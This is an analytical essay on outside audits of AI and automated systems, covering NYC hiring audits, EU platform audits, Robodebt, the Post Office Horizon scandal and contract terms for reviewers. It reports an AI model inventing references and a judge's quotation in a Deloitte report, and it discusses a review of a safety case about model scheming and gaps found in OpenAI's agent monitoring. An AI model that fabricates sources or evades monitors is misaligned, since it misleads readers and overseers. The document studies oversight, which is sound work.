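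Other audits pooled data from several employers that used the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit containing little or none of its own data, even if it sets a higher pass mark than the other employers and rejects different people.

More than half of the audits (54%) reported at least one impact ratio above 1. That is impossible under the law's definition, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these results to different interpretations of which groups to compare. Anyone who knew the definition could have spotted the problem without access to the tool.

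Missing data is harder to fix. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Sometimes these were most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group nobody knows, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

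s/(a + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that they all belonged to the group and that the tool selected them. Suppose a tool selects 45% of men and 40% of women (80 of 200), a ratio of 0.89. If 100 more applicants did not state their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

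On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Still, the audits found possible discrimination. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Some employers were evidently willing to publish results that could embarrass them.

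### Employers who published nothing

Many more employers published no audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as if they were applying for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

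The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, since it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

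An employer can cite human oversight to avoid an outside audit by saying that a recruiter treats the software's score as one factor among several. Nobody has to check whether the recruiter does. If she follows the score every time, the software is in effect making the decision without an outside audit.

Some employers paid for an audit and did not publish it. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors interviewed had clients who declined to publish. The employers had a financial reason to decline, because the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates win a larger sum in court.

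The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers pay for audits, and half of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If 80% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 20% of those with bad results do, the public sees 50 audits, and ten of them show a low ratio. A reader would conclude that 20% of the tools had a problem, when the real share was 50%.

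Auditors who want to look deeper may be unable to, because most employers lease the software and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to its inner workings or training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can therefore be thorough or minimal, depending on the auditor.

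### What the city's own reviewers missed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly by responding to complaints. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

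The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even before calling, rejected candidates would have had trouble knowing what to complain about, because without a notice from the employer they would have no reason to think software was involved.

The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these may not be violations, but even if half are not, the department missed most of the rest. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

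This second review in effect rechecked the regulator's work, and it succeeded even though the staff relied on public documents. But those documents could not show whether any of the tools discriminated. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would at least let the department compare the audit with the software.

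### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has given the auditors an early role in assessing compliance. The audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertising, though much of what the auditors examine, such as terms and conditions, is not AI.

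Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, of 23 services. Auditors judged that the services had failed to meet 6% of their obligations, down from 11% the year before. They gave a fully positive opinion on 79% and a positive opinion with comments on the other 15%.

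Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall. Both results can be true because a service that fails five of 80 obligations has failed only 6% of them, but its auditor still can't report that it complies with the law.

The most common failure was in how platforms respond to people who report illegal content. The platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In 43% of the audit reports, the auditor found that the platform had not met this duty. The duty is easy to test, because an auditor can compare the dates on a sample of messages and check whether they mention an appeal.

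The fall from 11% to 6% may reflect real improvement, but the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Auditors often withheld an opinion where the Commission was already investigating a platform, so outsiders learn least about the duties where there is already some reason to suspect a problem. Albert traces the withheld opinions to guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen, but Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

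In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok managed "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. For most other services, they mainly checked that the platform had a documented process for assessing such risks and had linked each one to some remedy, so a platform could pass even if it had assessed the wrong risks.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave opinions even on matters the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions about risk management. Its findings included gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommendation algorithm. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. By KPMG's count, X received no negative opinions on any individual obligation in the second round.

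X may have become more compliant, and companies are free to change auditors, but the audit record would have improved in the same way if nothing at X had changed. The DSA lets a platform choose its auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat could before the state began assigning auditors at random.

A paid auditor can give a client an unfavorable rating and keep the job. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten their privacy and push them to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some of the 2026 reports, which make up the third round, have not yet been published, so it is too early to compare that round with the earlier ones.

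### How the auditors tested the algorithms

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the methods in four first-round reports. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. All four auditing teams faced the same legal duties, but they tested them in very different ways:

| The platform's duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
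|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the algorithm recommends posts | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the year |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users it knows are minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
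| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on a contract that made another party responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

Checking that a control exists does not show whether it has any effect. A user could switch off personal recommendations and still see much the same videos. An advertiser who can't select "pregnant women" might reach most of them by selecting people interested in prams, which a test for banned keywords would not detect.

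Accepting a user's stated age is an even weaker check. If a 12-year-old claims to be 19, she counts as an adult, and the audit finds that the platform was correct to treat her as one.

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted lacking evidence, while the other three platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that is typical, auditors have an incentive to keep quiet about the limits of their work. But KPMG audited TikTok and EY audited the others, so KPMG may simply have been stricter. The researchers also saw only the public reports, and EY may have given its accuracy figures in the confidential versions.

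The auditors used methods from financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, interviewed staff, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These methods work well for checking a rule that payments need two signatures, because a rule in force today will probably be in force next month. But a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, so it may behave differently by the time the auditors' report comes out.

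Auditors who rely on a platform's account of its own algorithm can also reach wrong conclusions. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which researchers set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed them. An auditor who only checked that each video came with an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false.

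Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors imitate users and record what the algorithm does. For instance, an auditor could register 40 accounts as 15-year-olds and have half of them watch football videos and the other half make-up tutorials. All 40 accounts would then watch the same video, and the auditor would compare the ads they saw. If the football accounts saw far more ads for football boots, the platform would probably be profiling children.

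An auditor could run this test without the platform's help, and a second team could repeat it to check the result. Small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, and platforms change so often that the findings soon go out of date. But the test measures what the algorithm does to a user, which is what the law is about.

### Deloitte's review of an Australian penalty system

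Australia's partly automated Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements, and can suspend their welfare payments. The employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the system worked as the law intended.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) found that the department could not properly trace the rules in its software back to the legislation. The review also found defects in the software, and Deloitte concluded that punitive assumptions about jobseekers had shaped the software's design.

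The first of these findings shows what an audit can add to live review. If nobody can match a rule in the software to a section of the law, nobody can be sure that a suspension is lawful, and a change in the law may never reach the software. A caseworker reviewing one suspension at a time might confirm that the system had followed its rules without learning that the rules had no legal basis.

But the report itself contained errors produced by AI. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published version and noticed that it cited a book a colleague had never written. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing the use of an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, as the Associated Press reported in October 2025.

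The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. The department has a point, since an invented book does not disprove a defect that Deloitte's staff found in the software. But the false quotation concerned the law, and a central question in the review was whether the system followed the law. Readers also had no way to tell which other passages a person had checked.

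Both Deloitte and the department could have caught the errors before publication. The original report listed around 140 references, and at five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in under 12 hours, a tiny part of the work on a A$440,000 job.

Rudge, who caught the errors, was unpaid, worked for neither side and happened to know the field. Rudge could check the report only because the department had published it. Audits of AI developers often need secrecy, which would rule out some of this checking, but an auditor could at least publish its references and describe its methods.

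### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide what outsiders may see. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. When a developer does give an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that no one had yet exceeded the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

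A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how much outsiders can learn from public information. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined the safety case, each for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from what the company had published. They praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and its tests, which made the review possible.

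The reviewers could judge whether the reasoning was sound. For example, DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found no case studies or other solid evidence for this in the document, and they offered two accidents as counterexamples. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

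These examples weaken DeepMind's assumption to different degrees. The document did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, while the CrowdStrike failure caused an estimated $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

The reviewers could not judge how the argument applied inside the company, because they lacked basic operational details:

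- They did not know whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- They did not know which teams used it, for what work, or what oversight applied to them. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few researchers or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- They had no analysis of what could go wrong and how badly, which engineers in other safety-critical industries would normally prepare before writing a safety case.
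- They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model, or had written it purely as research.

The second of these gaps probably mattered most. A mistake by a model that summarises papers for 20 researchers is a nuisance, but the same mistake in code for Google Search could affect billions of people. The reviewers needed to know which case they were judging to decide how strong the evidence had to be.

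DeepMind may well have had all these details and not published them, so their absence does not show that its precautions were poor. Not every criticism points to a danger, either. The reviewers marked the document down where it departed from the method they used for building safety cases, but it could break that method's rules and still reach the right conclusion.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that outsiders with deep access found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered, and OpenAI has since widened that coverage. Developers can refuse such access unless a law or contract requires it.

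### Where the law requires an outside audit

Few laws require outside audits of AI. New York City's covers hiring tools, and the DSA covers the largest online services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list as a very large search engine in August 2026. The first audit reports for services added in 2024 were due in 2025, so ChatGPT's first report will probably appear in 2027. The auditor will check compliance with DSA duties, which cover only part of what the model can do.

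Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. These developers are few and well known, so they should find it harder than New York's employers to avoid an audit by claiming that the law doesn't cover them.

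Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires an outside body to assess only some high-risk systems, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval. Providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including software that helps decide who receives benefits. The company that built the benefits office's model would therefore not need an outside auditor, even after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

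Where no law requires an outside auditor, an AI "audit" may not involve one. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for published work on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58, about two-thirds of which proposed an auditing method rather than applying an existing one. In aviation, such an audit needs an independent, external auditor, but Davis and colleagues note that AI audits often lack independent oversight. Their search ended in November 2024 and covered only published work, so it would have missed newer audits and any that companies commissioned privately.

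Davis and colleagues also cite research finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model alone, while only 3% examine the full system. An audit of the model alone could easily miss the benefits office's blank addresses. To notice the fault, an auditor would also have to look at the form that leaves the address out.

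## What happens after an outsider finds a fault

Even if an auditor looks at that form and works out why people in shelters are losing their benefits, the payments will keep stopping until someone changes the form or the model, which the auditor usually can't do. An auditor has causal power only if somebody acts on the report. Whoever receives the report may only glance at it, as Gujarat's pollution regulator mostly did with its audit reports, or may prefer that nobody else sees it. An auditor who insists on an answer may lose the contract.

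The scandals over the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software and Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments show what clients can do with an unwelcome finding. Both automated systems followed fixed rules and were not modern AI, so they are poor evidence about how hard AI faults are to find. They are better evidence about what happens after a fault is found, because that depended mostly on the clients. If anything, a client could dismiss a finding about AI more easily, because an AI fault can be harder to reproduce than an accounting error.

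### Second Sight and the Post Office

From 1999, Post Office branches recorded their sales and cash on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, faulty Horizon data led to around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015.

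In July 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. Its interim report of July 2013 described two software defects that had affected 76 branches. The investigators had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office emphasised this in public.

The finding had a larger effect in private. A week after the interim report, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, warned that a Fujitsu expert had known of bugs and not told the courts. The Post Office had therefore failed in its duty to disclose evidence that could help defendants. It largely stopped prosecuting people using Horizon data, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people already convicted, who learned of it only in 2020.

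Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a new mediation scheme, which a working group under a retired appeal judge supervised. The investigators asked for the Post Office's full legal files on the prosecutions, which could have shown whether its staff had looked for a software fault before accusing anyone. The Post Office refused to hand over the complete files, as the investigators told a committee of MPs in February 2015. The investigators also failed to get full details of the suspense accounts, where the Post Office held money it could not match to a transaction. A branch's "missing" money might have ended up there without anyone having stolen it.

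In March 2015, the Post Office closed the working group and gave Second Sight a month's notice, saying that it had finished investigating the complaints and no longer needed the group. In its last general report, completed in April, Second Sight concluded that Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view in some circumstances, and that the Post Office had often gone to court without finding out why money appeared to be missing. The Post Office rejected the criticisms and continued to defend Horizon.

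The subpostmasters then had to prove the fault themselves. They won their High Court case in 2019, and courts quashed the first convictions in 2020 (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026). In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, said that 9,100 people had so far received more than £1.2 billion in compensation.

A public inquiry has heard evidence about these events but has not yet ruled on why the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, because the only volume of its final report published so far covers the human impact and compensation. The sequence of events shows that the organisation under investigation could decide which files the investigators saw and when their work ended, but it does not prove that the Post Office wanted to silence them.

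### PwC and the missing report

Robodebt compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. The system would average her A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, count A$13,000 as unreported income, and bill her unless she could prove otherwise.

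The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had reason to expect this. In 2014, its analysis found that over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme went ahead and recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people.

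Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017. The following month, it hired the consulting firm PwC for A$853,859 before tax to review its compliance work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and interviews. In its proposal, PwC promised to ask what legal basis the department's rules had. However, the agreed work did not include checking for the scheme's central fault, which was that averaging produced inaccurate debts.

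PwC's team worked in the department's offices, close to the officials responsible for the scheme. One of those officials, Jason McNamara, later said the department had been buying "arms, legs and brains" rather than outputs. In March, a PwC partner wrote to a colleague that the minister wanted to know how to limit spending and recover more money.

PwC prepared slides for the minister, and Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, repeatedly asked for changes. Late one evening in April, she suggested adding a clear statement that an online system was still the right approach, if PwC agreed. A PwC partner agreed 13 minutes later. By the end of the month, the same partner was asking how far the firm was "selling the message of Malisa in particular versus presenting our analysis and views".

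PwC presented the slides to the minister on 22 May 2017. At about the same time, the department gave the firm a second contract, to help carry out the changes. PwC had also nearly finished a written report, one draft of which ran to 106 pages. In it, PwC supported the scheme's overall aim but called for the scheme to be redesigned and the expected savings to be revised. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, told Parliament that the draft put the error rate at 27% or more, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*.

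PwC never delivered the report, although the contract required one. Neither side has any written record of why. In June, an official asked PwC to send its final invoice, and the department paid it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission found the report far more critical than the slides. It inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, had decided that the report would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard further evidence and disagreed. It concluded that Golightly had more likely made the decision, without Campbell, because a written report might leak or become public through a freedom of information request. It also considered the slides just as damning as the report. Golightly had died before the Royal Commission began, so neither inquiry could hear her account.

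The disagreement affects what a contract should require. If the Royal Commission was right about the slides, the minister did not get the full findings, and delivering the report might have changed his mind. If the anti-corruption body was right, he saw the main problems and the scheme continued anyway, so delivering the report would have achieved little unless it had also reached someone outside the government. PwC's draft did not call for an end to the scheme either, so the report probably would not have stopped Robodebt by itself.

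PwC had little to gain by insisting on delivering the report, since it had been paid and had more work from the same client. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, suggested to a witness during a hearing that the department had given PwC a "nod and a wink" to bury the report, but this was not a finding. After the Royal Commission published its conclusions, PwC said it would repay the fee in full, according to Crikey (2023).

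### The legal opinion that ended averaging

One outsider's finding helped to stop Robodebt. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, an independent lawyer who advises the Australian government, concluded that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security law. That November, the government conceded a Federal Court case over one woman's debt and announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. It later cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid.

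Others had already reached much the same conclusion. In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an official at Human Services then misled Social Services staff about the proposal, and ministers approved it on the understanding that the law did not need to change.

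In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme and found it consistent with the law. The anti-corruption body found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. According to the Royal Commission, officials handed over the 2014 advice but withheld the instructions given to the lawyer, which would have shown that the advice was about essentially the same scheme. The Ombudsman was independent of the department and could not lose a contract, but still reached the wrong conclusion without those instructions.

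In August 2018, Social Services received advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, that averaging was unlawful. It left the advice as a draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

The Solicitor-General's opinion was harder to set aside. It came from the government's senior legal adviser and answered a narrow question about whether the method was lawful. The government also faced a court case that it was likely to lose. Any of these could have been decisive, so the episode doesn't prove that a senior outsider can stop a system. But it shows that the same finding can have very different effects depending on who delivers it and whether the client can postpone a response.

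OpenAI's response to METR's findings is a more recent example from AI, but those findings were easier to act on. OpenAI had to extend a monitoring system it already wanted to work, whereas Robodebt's managers would have had to give up savings they had promised the government.

### Contract terms that give an overseer authority

A contract can make it harder for a client to suppress bad news, though it can't make the client welcome it. Six terms would have addressed particular failures in these cases, but each has drawbacks.

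**Access to records.** Second Sight needed a right to see the prosecution files, and someone other than the Post Office to settle disputes over access. With those files, it might have shown years earlier that the Post Office had prosecuted people without investigating Horizon properly. Giving access takes staff time and risks leaking private information. Sharing legal advice can also weaken a client's right to keep it out of court. The client can reduce these risks by having the contractor read sensitive files at the client's offices. An AI supplier may charge for sharing records that belong to it.

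**Power to pause a decision.** The Department of Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017, then resumed it without fixing the central fault. If an outside reviewer could have kept new debts on hold until the department justified income averaging, fewer people would have received false bills. The same power would have come too late for most people convicted in the Horizon cases, because the Post Office had prosecuted them before it hired Second Sight.

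Pausing the system costs money when its flags are correct. Suppose the benefits office's model flags 15 claims with blank addresses a week, 12 of them wrongly. The two-day pause in the office's strong contract would release about six payments, of which one would be an overpayment. If each payment is €400, the office risks €400 to protect about five people from losing theirs. In a category where most flags were correct, a pause would release more overpayments and protect fewer people, which is a reason to keep pauses short. The official who decides what happens next should have to give reasons for restarting the system, because otherwise the pause may change nothing.

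PwC reported to the people whose programme it was reviewing. In early May 2017, it gave a paper copy of its draft to McNamara, a manager in the department, who does not appear to have shared it. When another part of the department asked him in June whether PwC had submitted a report, he took the question for office politics. If the contract had required PwC to send its findings to the department's audit committee and the Ombudsman as well, one manager could not have kept them from everyone else.

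This would give the client less control over how others hear about its mistakes, and staff may speak less freely to a contractor who reports to a regulator. Senior people would also have to read the reports. To limit that work, the contractor could send the board only serious faults and any that managers have left unresolved for a month. Second Sight's experience shows that a reporting route also needs protection from the client. The firm had access to a working group with an independent chair, but the Post Office could close the group.

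A right to publish would have made it pointless for the department to stop PwC's report for fear of a leak, if that is what happened. It would also help people the system has harmed. Convicted subpostmasters could have used evidence about Horizon in their appeals. Confidentiality can last long after a contract ends. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Reports and statements* lists a 2022 statement by its chair about non-disclosure agreements and Second Sight, seven years after the firm's dismissal.

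Publication may be the contract term that could harm the client most, because it could lead to lawsuits, bad press or attacks on a weakness the client has not yet fixed. Some clients would respond by asking fewer questions. In January 2017, the Human Services department's chief lawyer recommended an outside legal review of the whole Robodebt process if the department wanted assurance. Golightly had worried that seeking outside advice might "scare the horses", and in effect turned the recommendation down. A right to publish a summary after 90 days, without personal data or security details, would give the client time to repair the fault and might deter fewer clients from commissioning a review.

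**Protection against dismissal.** The Post Office could end Second Sight's work with a month's notice while complaints were still under investigation. A contract could instead run until the investigators finish an agreed set of cases, and allow earlier dismissal only for misconduct or poor work, and only if an outsider approves. The client might then have to keep paying a contractor it considers slow or unfair, which could cost €60,000 if six months remained at €10,000 a month. A cheaper version would let the client stop new work at any time but require it to pay for and accept a final report on the work already done.

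A client can also influence a contractor by offering more work, as PwC's second contract shows, even if nobody intended it as a reward. The client could bar its reviewer from bidding to fix the faults it finds, but would then have to pay another firm to learn the system. Or someone outside the programme under review could decide whether to award the extra work.

Social Services could leave the Clayton Utz advice as a draft because nobody had to accept or reject it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not. A contract for AI oversight could require the client, within 30 days, to fix a serious fault or explain in writing why it disagrees or will accept the risk.

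The legal exposure matters much more than the staff time. A manager who has written "we know about the blank addresses and will keep the rule" can't later tell a court that nobody knew. That gives the manager a good reason to fix the rule, but also a reason to discourage the contractor from putting the fault in writing. A client can also meet the duty to respond by giving a bad answer. The Post Office responded to Second Sight by rejecting its criticisms. The contract should therefore require evidence with each answer and require that both the finding and the answer go to the board.

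These terms also reinforce each other. A contractor with the right to publish may still keep quiet if it can be dismissed, and even with a secure contract it may have nothing to publish if it cannot see the files.

### Who enforces the terms

PwC's contract already required a final report. The department didn't want it, PwC didn't insist, and no one else could object. The Royal Commission considered dropping the report to be a change to the contract, but nobody had recorded it. The client and the contractor could drop any of the six terms in the same way if it suited them both.

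Someone else therefore needs the power to enforce the contract. English law, for example, lets a contract give a third party the right to enforce a term. The benefits office could give that right to the city's auditor, and require the auditor's consent before the parties change any of the six terms. It could also hold back the last fifth of the contractor's fee until the auditor confirms receiving the final report. Such a condition would cost the office very little, and would have given PwC a reason to ask where to send its report.

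Few clients will agree to all these terms voluntarily, especially if they have a lot to hide. A small contractor that demands them may lose the job to one that doesn't. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the same terms for every outside review it relies on, so that all bidders have to work under them.
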